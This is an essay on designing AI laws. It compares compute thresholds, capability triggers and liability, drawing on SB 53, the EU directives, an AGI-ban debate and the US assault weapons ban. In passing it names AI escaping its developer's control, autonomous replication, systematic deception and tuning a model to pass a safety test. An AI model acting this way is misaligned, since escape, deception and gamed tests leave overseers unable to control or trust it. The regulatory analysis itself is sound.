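# Capability-based and outcome-based regulation of AI: why rules aimed at a harm can miss it

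## What an AI rule can be attached to

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce injuries and losses such as a cyberattack on a hospital, a faked sexual image, or a job application rejected by a biased screening program. The injury or loss that lawmakers want a rule to reduce is its target harm. Most rules can apply before that harm happens because they are tied to a marker. A marker is a measurable property that lawmakers expect to accompany the harm, such as the amount of computation used to build a system. A capability-based rule applies when a system can do a named thing, or when the law presumes it can because of the computation used to build it. An outcome-based rule attaches a ban, a duty or a penalty to the harm itself.

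US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI. State AI bills vary widely in subject. Colorado's AI Act concerns bias in automated decisions, while California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic accidents and attacks. Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

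### The chain from chips to harm

AI developers start with inputs, mainly specialised chips. They run the chips for weeks or months to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers also choose design features, such as filters or hidden labels on the output. The finished model has capabilities that people put to various uses, some of which lead to harm.

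Lawmakers have attached or proposed rules at every link. The US export controls that began in late 2022 apply to chips. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is tied to training compute. It covers "frontier models", a loose term for general-purpose models near the highest capability of their time, which each law defines in its own way. SB 53 defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

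California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative models to make watermarking possible. This is a feature-based rule, one attached to a physical or design property of the product. A bill introduced in June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A capability-based rule like this may need a capability threshold, a level of tested ability above which it applies. Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots is a use-based rule. Other rules are attached to outcomes. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images after a victim notifies them, and courts can award damages to people whom an AI product has injured.

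An entity-based rule stands beside the chain. It applies to a company because of its size, spending or activity, whatever model the company builds.

What a rule is attached to affects how soon anyone can tell whether it applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, explains that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, since it has to budget for it. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public occur only after release. This timing limits which duties make sense. For example, a developer who discovers after release that a law covers its model can no longer follow that law's requirements on choosing training data.

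Early links are usually easier to police as well. Chips can be counted, and few companies make them. *Mapping AI Policy* puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80–95% and notes that ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print advanced chips. A government can watch a handful of suppliers more easily than it can watch everyone who types a request into a chatbot, some of whom are anonymous or abroad.

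The government gives up precision when it regulates early in the chain. A limit on chip sales holds back medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work. A model that can discuss virology in detail may help someone make a pathogen or a vaccine. Nobody knows who is asking and why until the point of use, and even then someone has to check, which is expensive at scale. A rule applied to an earlier link can therefore usually take effect sooner and more cheaply, but it is less closely tied to the harm. Sexual images of children are an exception. They are harmful whatever the context, so a rule that stops a model from producing them loses little precision by applying early.

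Lawyers call a rule ex ante if it takes effect before the harm occurs and ex post if it takes effect afterwards.

### Under-inclusive and over-inclusive rules

A trigger that is only loosely related to the harm a rule targets produces two kinds of error. The rule is under-inclusive if it fails to cover some things that cause the harm, and over-inclusive if it covers things that do not. Suppose 10 of the 100 models on the market are dangerous, and a threshold covers 12 models, 6 of them dangerous. The threshold misses 4 dangerous models and covers 6 that are not dangerous.

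| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Not covered | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The rule is under-inclusive because it misses 4 dangerous models, and over-inclusive because it covers 6 harmless ones. Adjusting it to reduce one fault will usually worsen the other. Suppose a lower threshold would cover 30 models, including all 10 dangerous ones. The number of harmless models under the rule would rise from 6 to 20. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. If missing a dangerous model does harm *M* and covering a harmless one does harm *W*, the total harm is 4*M* + 6*W* under the first threshold and 20*W* under the lower one. The lower threshold is better whenever *M* is more than three and a half times *W*. People who agree on every number in the table can therefore disagree about the threshold, because those who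 expect catastrophe from a missed model will accept a great deal of over-inclusion and those who think the danger is slight will not.

Some lawyers object on principle to over-inclusive rules, because they burden people who have done nothing wrong. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007) answered them in *Regulation by generalization* with the case of coverless magazines. Retailers used to claim refunds on unsold magazines by sending back only the covers and promising to destroy the rest. Some sold the coverless copies instead. New York banned the sale of coverless magazines, but the state's highest court struck down the ban in 1961 because a seller might conceivably be honest.

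Schauer and Zeckhauser concede that using a marker adds a second possible error. If 99% of such sales are fraudulent, and courts convict when they are 99% sure that the sale took place, the chance that a convicted seller did no real wrong is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or nearly 2%. Under a law against the fraud itself, it would be about 1%. But they see no difference in kind between the two errors, and point out that the seller knew about the ban. Most regulation works in the same indirect way. Traffic law forbids driving through a red light, even when doing so endangers nobody. Travellers must report more than $10,000 in cash at the US border, although carrying it is legal.

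That seems right, but the argument then depends on how large the errors are. The 99% figure for magazines was a plausible guess, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI models, because the worst harms lawmakers have in mind have not happened often enough to estimate one.

### The marker and the duty

A law's marker determines who must comply. The duty, which is what they must do, is a separate choice, and a single law can take its marker from one end of the chain and its duty from the other.

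SB 53 uses training compute, including compute for later modifications, to identify the models it covers, but its main duties concern "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as harm from one of these risks, within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, have further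 duties, including publishing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

SB 53 is therefore only partly a compute rule, but its duty to report incidents doesn't apply to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If a model below that threshold contributed to a mass poisoning, the statute would encourage its developer to report the incident but would not require it. The legislature acknowledged this gap in the statute's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may call for another law.

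The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal from July 2026, has a similar structure. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size, including assessments of catastrophic risk.

Over-inclusion also matters more when the duty is heavier. For a frontier developer below the revenue line, the transparency report that SB 53 requires with each new model lists details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. If the model is harmless, the developer has done a little unnecessary work. If the duty were to obtain a licence before training, the same errors would burden developers far more, and lawmakers would need a much more accurate marker.

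### Rules, standards and generalisations

So far "rule" has meant any legal requirement. Legal theorists also use the word more narrowly, in contrast to a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards: An Economic Analysis*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a court or an agency gives a standard its content afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive safely is a standard. In AI law, the 10^26 threshold is a rule. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, set a standard, because it told companies that build high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to keep those systems from discriminating against consumers.

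A rule typically takes more effort to create than a standard, because somebody has to work out the answer in advance. A standard takes more effort to follow and apply, because each person must guess what a court will later decide and each court must decide it. A rule is therefore worth the extra effort when the same question comes up thousands of times, as it does on a road. Few companies build frontier AI models, so the effort of writing a rule for them is harder to justify, but a standard whose meaning becomes clear only after a catastrophe is not much use either.

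Kaplow also separates timing from detail, since both rules and standards can be simple or intricate. Rules therefore need not fit poorly. Lawmakers can add conditions to a crude threshold until it fits better, though this makes it harder to apply.

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why rules fit imperfectly. He treats every rule as a generalisation that serves a background justification. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, serves the aim that only responsible people should drive, but some fifteen-year-olds are responsible and some forty-year-olds are not. An official could treat the age as a rule of thumb and look to the justification in each case, but Schauer argues that the age would then hardly work as a rule. In his view, a rule exists to the extent that officials follow the generalisation even where it gives the wrong answer. Lawmakers who use rules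 therefore accept some under- and over-inclusion in exchange for limiting officials' discretion.

Schauer adds that one of the two errors is easier to correct than the other. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign can easily admit a guide dog, but using the sign to exclude a bear or a pig looks more like making up a new rule. He warns that this difference depends on how one feels about officials overreaching. The same difference applies to AI rules. A developer is unlikely to sue an agency for waiving a duty for an obviously harmless model, but probably will sue if the agency extends the duty to a dangerous model below the threshold, unless the statute gave the agency that power. The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator that power. The regulator may weigh evidence besides compute, and a scientific panel can alert it to models below the numerical threshold.

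### How a rule misses

A rule can fail to reduce its target harm in at least five ways, and each calls for a different repair.

1. The marker is wrong. The property has too weak a tie to the harm, however carefully the drafters describe it. Critics said this of the pistol grips and similar features by which the 1994 US assault weapons ban identified rifles.

2. The wording is loose. The drafters had a sensible target, but the text describes something else. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, found this in definitions of AI itself. Defining it as a system that can achieve goals brings in programs that play games, and leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal. He would have lawmakers name the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that cause the risk, and leave the term "AI" out of the scope.

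3. Companies redesign. They change the product until the marker no longer applies, and the harm stays where it was. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine an inspector who fines factories for broken windows, since owners who neglect windows tend to neglect safety too. Owners would fix the windows and leave the dangerous machines alone. The risk is greatest where, as here, marker and harm merely share a cause. An AI developer could do much the same by tuning a model to pass a required safety test. Buyers can also defeat a rule by substitution, switching to an unregulated product that serves the same purpose.

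4. The rule ages. A marker that tracked the harm when the law passed stops tracking it, without anyone trying to evade it. Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually misses more of the models that it was written to catch. For this reason SB 53 orders a state agency to review its definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

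5. The rule acts too late. This is the weakness of outcome-based rules, which may describe the harm perfectly and still do nothing until someone has suffered it. The threat of a penalty can deter beforehand, but only people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. Damages cannot rerun an election that a fake video swung, and a company whose product has caused more harm than the company is worth cannot pay for all of it.

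## Deciding whether a rule can wait for the harm

A law that applies only after harm occurs can still make people more careful beforehand, as the prospect of paying damages does with surgeons. It can do the same for AI developers if somebody will be around to enforce it and the responsible company can pay, but neither is certain for the worst harms lawmakers worry about.

### The dispute over banning AGI

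Some campaigners want an international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, criticized how they define AGI in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, which started a long argument in September 2025 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. She wrote that she kept seeing proposals to ban anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. She argued that such a ban cannot take effect until the damage is done, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

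She would ban precursors instead. Her examples, offered only as illustrations, were the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale and deceive systematically. A company that built a system with a banned ability would be liable regardless of its intent. If safety researchers don't do this work, she expects policymakers to fall back on compute limits and company lawyers to find ways round them. Multinationals already do this with tax law, and she guesses that they get away with about 80% of what the law was meant to stop. An AGI ban that companies could avoid to that extent would be useless.

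One reader doubted that many proposals fit Hernandez's description, saying that most define AGI by training compute or chips. The reader cited the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which proposes a ban on owning more than eight top-end AI chips. Hernandez conceded that her claim was "probably too broad" and said she had campaign language in mind. Another reader said a slogan doesn't have to read like a statute. Hernandez agreed, but said it becomes a problem when a lawmaker asks for specifics and gets the slogan again.

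Her own legal examples vary in how well they fit. Under EU data protection law, a company can be fined for poor security even if nobody breaks in, so the law can apply before any harm occurs. But its requirement of "appropriate" security measures is a standard rather than a bright line. European product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product however careful it was, but only after the product has hurt someone. Strict liability means the victim doesn't have to prove fault, but it doesn't make the law apply any sooner. US export control fits best, since a company breaks the law as soon as it ships restricted software without a licence.

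### What the nuclear figures do

Hernandez's main model is nuclear arms control. In her account, nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned specific things at measurable thresholds: tests with any nuclear yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. The figures are real, but their legal functions differ from the ones she describes.

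The Non-Proliferation Treaty, reproduced in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Understanding the text of the treaty*, does not mention the two weights. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". It defines neither term and sets no quantity. A country would violate the treaty by building a bomb with 5 kg of plutonium, but it could keep tonnes of plutonium in a civilian programme if it accepted inspections. Those inspections cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, whatever the amount.

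The weights come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections and calls them "significant quantities". They are the approximate amounts from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The uranium figure counts only the uranium-235 in the material. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the agency uses these quantities to decide how often to inspect, so that nobody can divert that much between visits. They are not the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Matching that would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money, so any change is politically charged. Moore thinks this arguably leaves a gap in the system. A precise threshold can therefore reflect what an agency can afford as well as the amount that is dangerous.

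The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement among 35 states. It has no legally binding provisions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer*, governments apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of systems above the line, but each makes its own decision. The guidelines cover exports and don't stop a country from building such missiles for itself.

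Five days before Hernandez's post, the United States changed how it applies the Missile Technology Control Regime to large drones without changing the figures of 500 kg and 300 km. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that the State Department announced it would review exports of these drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters expected the change to allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. An earlier reinterpretation, described in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, also kept the figures the same but moved some drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h into a less restricted category in 2020.

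The MTCR restricts exports by intended use as well as by the figures. The presumption against export also applies to any missile, listed or not, that the exporting government judges to be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction. Exporters also need permission for unlisted goods if the authorities have warned that the goods may be meant for such a weapon.

The ban on nuclear tests is the broadest of the four. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits any nuclear explosion, and its text doesn't mention yield. According to the Arms Control Association, the interpretation that the ban covers explosions of any yield, however small, rests on the negotiating record. The United States decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. Negotiators also rejected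 a proposal to ban preparations for a test, the nearest thing to a ban on precursors, because they thought it unnecessary, too hard to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. The treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, a condition that the Arms Control Association (2025) calls onerous.

Nuclear arms control supports Hernandez on timing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids a country to build a bomb, whether or not anyone uses it. Arms control supports her less on precision, because the prohibitions are broad and inspectors and export officials mostly use the numbers to decide where to look. But she could fairly reply that governments can leave "nuclear weapon" undefined because everyone knows roughly what one is, which isn't true of AGI.

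### Replies in favour of broad wording

One reader warned that a precise list of prohibitions can fail to serve its purpose, citing the US assault weapons ban. The ban was meant to reduce gun deaths but, the reader said, it largely regulated how guns looked and left more powerful hunting rifles legal. For superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, the reader wanted the leaders of the United States and China to become convinced that it could kill them and their children. The leaders would then publish a long list of forbidden acts, also forbid any method not on the list, and threaten military strikes to enforce all of it. The reader argued that sanctions and attacks on enrichment plants have done more than detailed legal rules to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

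Hernandez thought a ban would fail this way. People who had worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI told her that successive drafts grew weaker after comments from the companies that were going to sign it, even though the code is voluntary. She said that whatever governments agree on, the text ends up with company lawyers whose job is to find a way around it.

The two approaches may be closer than they sound. The guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) already combine a precise list with a clause covering whatever the list omits, so there is precedent for drafting such a rule. Keeping officials willing to use the clause is harder. When the United States wanted to sell more drones, neither the list's numerical limits nor the broad clause stopped it.

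A second reply defends fuzzy definitions. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024), the blog post that Hernandez was answering, observes that courts already judge things they can't see, such as what a killer intended and believed when they decide whether a killing was murder. The post suggests making it illegal to write an AGI, to pay someone whose job is to make one, or to conspire to make one. A company founded to build a nuclear bomb would presumably be shut down well before it smuggled uranium, and the same might go for AGI. Even a ban that people could physically evade would slow the work, since researchers generally want to publish and to be seen doing something acceptable. But tsvibt, who claims no expertise in policy, admits that the definition is still a problem, because a company could say it was only building a general tool for scientists.

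Hernandez answered that society can live with a court confusing murder with manslaughter, because that error does not end civilisation. She added that murderers go to prison, whereas she expects an AGI ban to rely on fines, as the EU's AI Act does, and rich companies can treat fines as a business expense.

The second answer is about the penalty, and a legislature could attach prison to a loosely worded offence. The first answer may even be a reason for loose wording, because a cautious company stays further from a legal limit when it doesn't know exactly where that limit is. But US courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for an ordinary person to understand, so a legislature that wants prison sentences has to define the offence fairly precisely.

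Another reader would put the burden on the developer by counting every system as AGI unless it met one of a few conditions, such as being trained only on narrow data like protein structures or being approved by a single governing body. Someone replied that a similar definition would make a glass of tap water a nuclear weapon. That is a fair objection to how the proposal uses the word "AGI", but a weaker objection to the proposal as law. Regulators already forbid the sale of new medicines until they approve them, without implying that every unapproved medicine is a poison. How burdensome such a rule is depends on how quickly regulators clear harmless products.

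The most practical counterexample came from a reader who is a lawyer in Tokyo. According to the lawyer, Japan's tax authority punishes aggressive tax avoidance far more readily than Western authorities do. It keeps the limits ambiguous and decides for itself when violating the spirit of the law counts as breaking it. It also publishes answers to questions from company lawyers, but does not consider itself bound by an answer that someone exploits in bad faith. The lawyer acknowledged that such a system could be corrupt or unstable, and credited the agency's professionalism for avoiding this. An AI authority could work the same way.

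Hernandez asked whether each decision was then subjective and made after the fact, and worried that companies would move their riskiest work to countries with looser rules. The reader replied that any global treaty has to deal with companies moving abroad. This is one person's account of one agency, and companies can learn how tax officials think from the thousands of cases those officials see each year, while an AI authority might see only a handful. Still, the account is evidence against the claim that lawyers will always defeat an imprecise rule.

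### Whether a risk is an outcome

Hernandez's argument about timing depends on reading the proposed ban as a ban on extinction itself, but the wording she criticised covers AI that *could* lead to extinction. A system can have that property before anyone dies, just as a bridge can be unsafe before it falls.

Law often acts on risk alone. Many US states make it a crime to recklessly expose someone to serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems if they are "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks in advance. In the comments, Hernandez herself called the EU's definition of systemic risk workable, and that definition depends on reasonably foreseeable effects.

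So a rule about "AI that could cause extinction" can apply before the harm occurs, but people can't agree on when it applies. An engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear, and a jury knows roughly how dangerous it is to fire a gun into a crowd. Nobody has a comparable basis for judging AI, and experts who have studied the question for years differ enormously. A developer could sincerely deny that its model posed any such risk, and a court asked to stop a training run would have to choose between expert witnesses. The court might well wait for clearer evidence, which would cause the delay that Hernandez feared.

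Lawmakers can deal with this by naming something measurable, as she recommends, or by naming an official who must decide before the company goes ahead, as licensing does. The licence condition can be as vague as "safe", because the applicant gets an answer in advance instead of having to guess what a court will say later. Vagueness then makes the process slower and more expensive and leaves room for favouritism, but the rule still applies before the company acts. A vague ban with no such official is the weakest arrangement, since a company can go ahead on its own reading of the words.

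### When liability is enough

For most harms nobody is proposing a ban, and the ordinary alternative to regulation is to let victims sue. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when this is good enough. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a journal the following year, identified four things that matter:

- **Knowledge.** If companies understand their own risks better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies.
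- **Ability to pay.** Liability loses force if the harm could exceed what the company owns.
- **The chance of a lawsuit.** It also loses force if victims may never sue, perhaps because they can't tell who hurt them.
- **Administrative costs.** Regulators have to check everyone, while courts deal only with cases in which something went wrong.

Shavell concluded that existing law broadly follows this pattern. It leaves typical accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulates major hazards to health and the environment. Shavell (2012) later showed in a simplified model that a negligence rule is cheaper to enforce than regulation because it applies only after harm occurs. Courts can therefore examine each case in more detail.

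A chatbot that gives one user dangerous medical advice does fairly well on this test. The developer knows more about the product than any official, the victim knows which chatbot it was, and most large developers could pay. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid does badly. The attackers may have used several models, or one that they downloaded and altered, and investigators may never find out which. The damage could also exceed the developer's assets. Even the first condition, the developer's better knowledge, favors waiting less than usual, since developers know their models well but have no better record of past catastrophes than anyone else. Waiting also saves little in administrative costs when a regulator has only a few frontier developers to check.

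### Companies that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court says it owes. Its victims go uncompensated, and its limited assets also affect how it behaves before any harm occurs. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argued that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. He also gave the example of an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

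Suppose an AI model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $20 million a year would cut that chance to 0.05%. The precaution would save society an average of $50 million a year (0.0005 × $100 billion), more than twice its cost. But a developer with $2 billion can lose only $2 billion, so the precaution would save the developer an average of just $1 million a year (0.0005 × $2 billion). If it considered only its own finances, it would not buy the precaution.

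That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for any harm its model causes. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. If courts regard the precaution as part of proper care, a developer that takes it escapes liability altogether, and one that skips it faces the full 0.1% chance of losing everything. The precaution is then worth twice as much to the developer:

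| What the developer can lose | Yearly value of the precaution to it under strict liability | Yearly value under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1 million | $2 million |
| $20 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $40 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million |

If the precaution costs $20 million, it pays for itself once the developer has $40 billion to lose under strict liability, or $20 billion under negligence. Both figures would double if victims had only a 50% chance of being able to trace the harm to the developer and sue.

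Shavell proved the general version of this result. Under strict liability, companies with very few assets take no care, and the others take more care the more assets they have. Under negligence, companies start to take full care at a level of assets below the size of the harm. This complicates Hernandez's view that strict liability is essential, though she mainly means penalties for building a dangerous system, which apply before any harm. When liability applies only after the harm, negligence can have a stronger effect than strict liability on a company that cannot pay in full. But negligence requires courts to know what proper care is, which is not yet settled for frontier AI.

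A regulator avoids most of the problem because it can penalize a developer without waiting for a rare disaster. If it inspected the $2 billion developer every year and fined it $25 million for skipping the precaution, the developer would save money by complying. The fine is much smaller than the $100 billion harm, but it is nearly certain and the company can afford it. But the regulator must know that the precaution is worth requiring.

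Insurance is the usual private remedy, but a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes has little reason to buy it, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. If the $2 billion developer insured fully against a $100 billion loss, 98% of the premium would go towards covering those losses. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2004) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such rules can also keep out small companies whose work is worth the risk. Insured companies also have less reason to be careful if the insurer can't see how careful they are. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers more easily than it can judge how thoroughly a developer has tested a model. Insurers would probably also be unwilling to take on $100 billion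 of risk from one company.

Being large helps an AI company pay for harm only up to a point. Alphabet could probably pay $100 billion after an accident, but a start-up could not, and a company valued mainly on investors' hopes might lose that value in the same week as the accident. No company could pay for human extinction, which would also leave no one to receive the payment.

### AI liability law in December 2026

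The EU has gone furthest in adapting liability to AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

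These changes mostly address Shavell's third condition, by making it easier to sue and win, and do less about the second. The old directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for a series of identical defects, at no less than €70 million, and the new one removes that option. But a company still cannot pay more than it has, and the directive does not require it to buy insurance. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special fund, but this gives the company no reason to be more careful.

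The directive also has gaps. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. A business that loses money cannot claim, nor can a person rejected by a biased hiring system, unless the rejection led to one of those harms. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time are also exempt in most cases, and an unforeseen ability in a new model might count as one. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025.

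The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so most claims rest on state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. Two Senate bills from that year would have opposite effects on developers' incentive to take care. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would strengthen it by classing AI systems as products and letting injured people sue developers in federal court. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would weaken it by shielding developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about how the models work. That would leave more of the checking to the professionals, who may know less about the model's faults than its developer does.

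Neither bill would make a small developer able to pay for a large disaster, but lawmakers can combine liability with regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) considers a situation in which regulators lack knowledge about the risks, and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Neither method then works properly by itself, and using both is generally better. Regulation can require the precautions that officials know to be worthwhile, and liability gives companies a reason to add the ones that only they know about. EU law combines the two. A developer that meets its obligations under the AI Act can still owe damages for a defective product, unless the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

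## Checking whether the marker tracks the harm: the 1994 US assault weapons ban

The drafters of a rule that must apply before the harm occurs can test its marker in advance. They can ask how much of the harm involves products with that property, and how much would remain if manufacturers removed the property and changed nothing else. The US assault weapons ban, in force from 1994 to 2004, is a useful example because it used two very different markers. It identified guns mainly by name and by military-style features, and magazines, the containers that feed ammunition into a gun, by how many rounds they held. Congress also ordered a study of the law's effects, so there is evidence on both markers.

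### What the law banned

The ten-year ban began on 13 September 1994. It applied to semiautomatic guns, which fire one bullet for each squeeze of the trigger and then load the next. Machine guns, which keep firing while the trigger is held down, had required a federal permit since 1934. Most semiautomatics stayed legal, but Congress wanted to remove the ones with features that looked useful to soldiers and criminals but unnecessary for sport or self-defence, according to the main evaluation of the law, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004).

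The statute named 18 models and variations, including the AR-15 rifle, rifles of the AK type, the Uzi and the TEC-9 pistol. It also banned shotguns with revolving cylinders, and exact copies of the named guns, whoever made them. A gun that escaped the list could still fail a features test, which generally banned any semiautomatic with two or more features from the list for its type:

| Type of gun | Listed features |
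|---|---|
| Rifle that takes a detachable magazine | Folding or telescoping stock; protruding pistol grip; bayonet mount; flash hider, or a threaded barrel to hold one; grenade launcher |
| Pistol that takes a detachable magazine | Magazine outside the pistol grip; threaded barrel; heat shroud around the barrel; unloaded weight above 50 ounces; design based on a fully automatic gun |
| Shotgun | Folding or telescoping stock; protruding pistol grip; fixed magazine holding more than five rounds; ability to take a detachable magazine |

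The federal firearms bureau eventually identified 118 models and variations that the law prohibited.

Supporters of the ban had reasons for restricting most of these features. A flash hider helps a shooter stay concealed at night, a folding stock makes a rifle easier to hide, and a shroud lets the shooter hold a barrel that rapid firing has made too hot to touch. Supporters especially emphasized pistol grips, which help a shooter keep control while firing many rounds quickly. Opponents answered that lawful owners had legitimate uses for the same features. Both sides could be right, but the ban's effect depended on how many shootings would have gone differently without the features, and few seem likely to have depended on a bayonet mount.

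The second marker, magazine capacity, was simpler. The law banned most magazines that held more than ten rounds, whatever gun they fitted. This affected far more of the market than the ban on assault weapons. Before the ban, about 40% of semiautomatic handgun models and most semiautomatic rifle models came with a larger magazine or had a version that did. In a national survey, about 18% of civilian guns had a magazine that large, while assault weapons made up perhaps 0.5% of civilian guns around 1990.

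Both bans let owners keep or sell any assault weapon or large magazine made before the law took effect, which left about 1.5 million assault weapons and nearly 25 million guns with large magazines in private hands. The exemption also covered old magazines from abroad, and importers brought in 4.8 million of them by the end of 2000. An appendix exempted several hundred models of hunting and recreational guns by name. Of these, 86 were semiautomatic, and some could accept large magazines.

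### The legal near-copies

Federal officials concentrated on exact copies of the named guns, so a manufacturer could bring back a banned gun by altering it slightly and keeping no more than one listed feature.

The TEC-9 was the assault weapon that criminals used most. It had a magazine outside the pistol grip, a threaded barrel and a barrel shroud. Its maker, Intratec, left off the thread and the shroud and sold the pistol as the AB-10, for "after ban". It was otherwise identical and accepted the old 32-round magazines. Colt did much the same with the AR-15. Its Match Target rifle kept the pistol grip but had no flash hider, threaded barrel or bayonet mount, and it accepted magazines made for the army's M-16. Other companies sold legal versions of the Uzi, the AK and the Belgian FAL.

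An early draft of the bill would have made this harder by covering "substantial substitutes" as well as exact copies, but legislators dropped those words to win votes. They also shortened the list of named guns, added the appendix of exempt ones, and removed a requirement to register sales of the exempted stock. The near-copies therefore resulted partly from compromises made to pass the law. Even under the broader wording, officials would have had to decide which similarities were substantial. The obvious similarity was that the AB-10 fired the same bullets at the same speed from the same magazine, but that would have applied equally to many pistols that Congress meant to leave alone.

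Koper and colleagues write that the listed features have little to do with how the guns operate. Assault weapons did not differ from other semiautomatics in firing mechanism, ammunition or the ability to take a detachable magazine. The researchers consider the large magazine the most functionally important feature of most assault weapons.

In April 1998 the Clinton administration took a similar view of imports and blocked 58 more foreign rifles, including some that resembled the AK-47 without its pistol grip, flash hider or bayonet mount. This time the marker was the ability to accept a large magazine made for a military rifle. A manufacturer could still redesign a rifle to avoid the rule, but only by giving up a capability that had some effect on how many people a shooter could hit.

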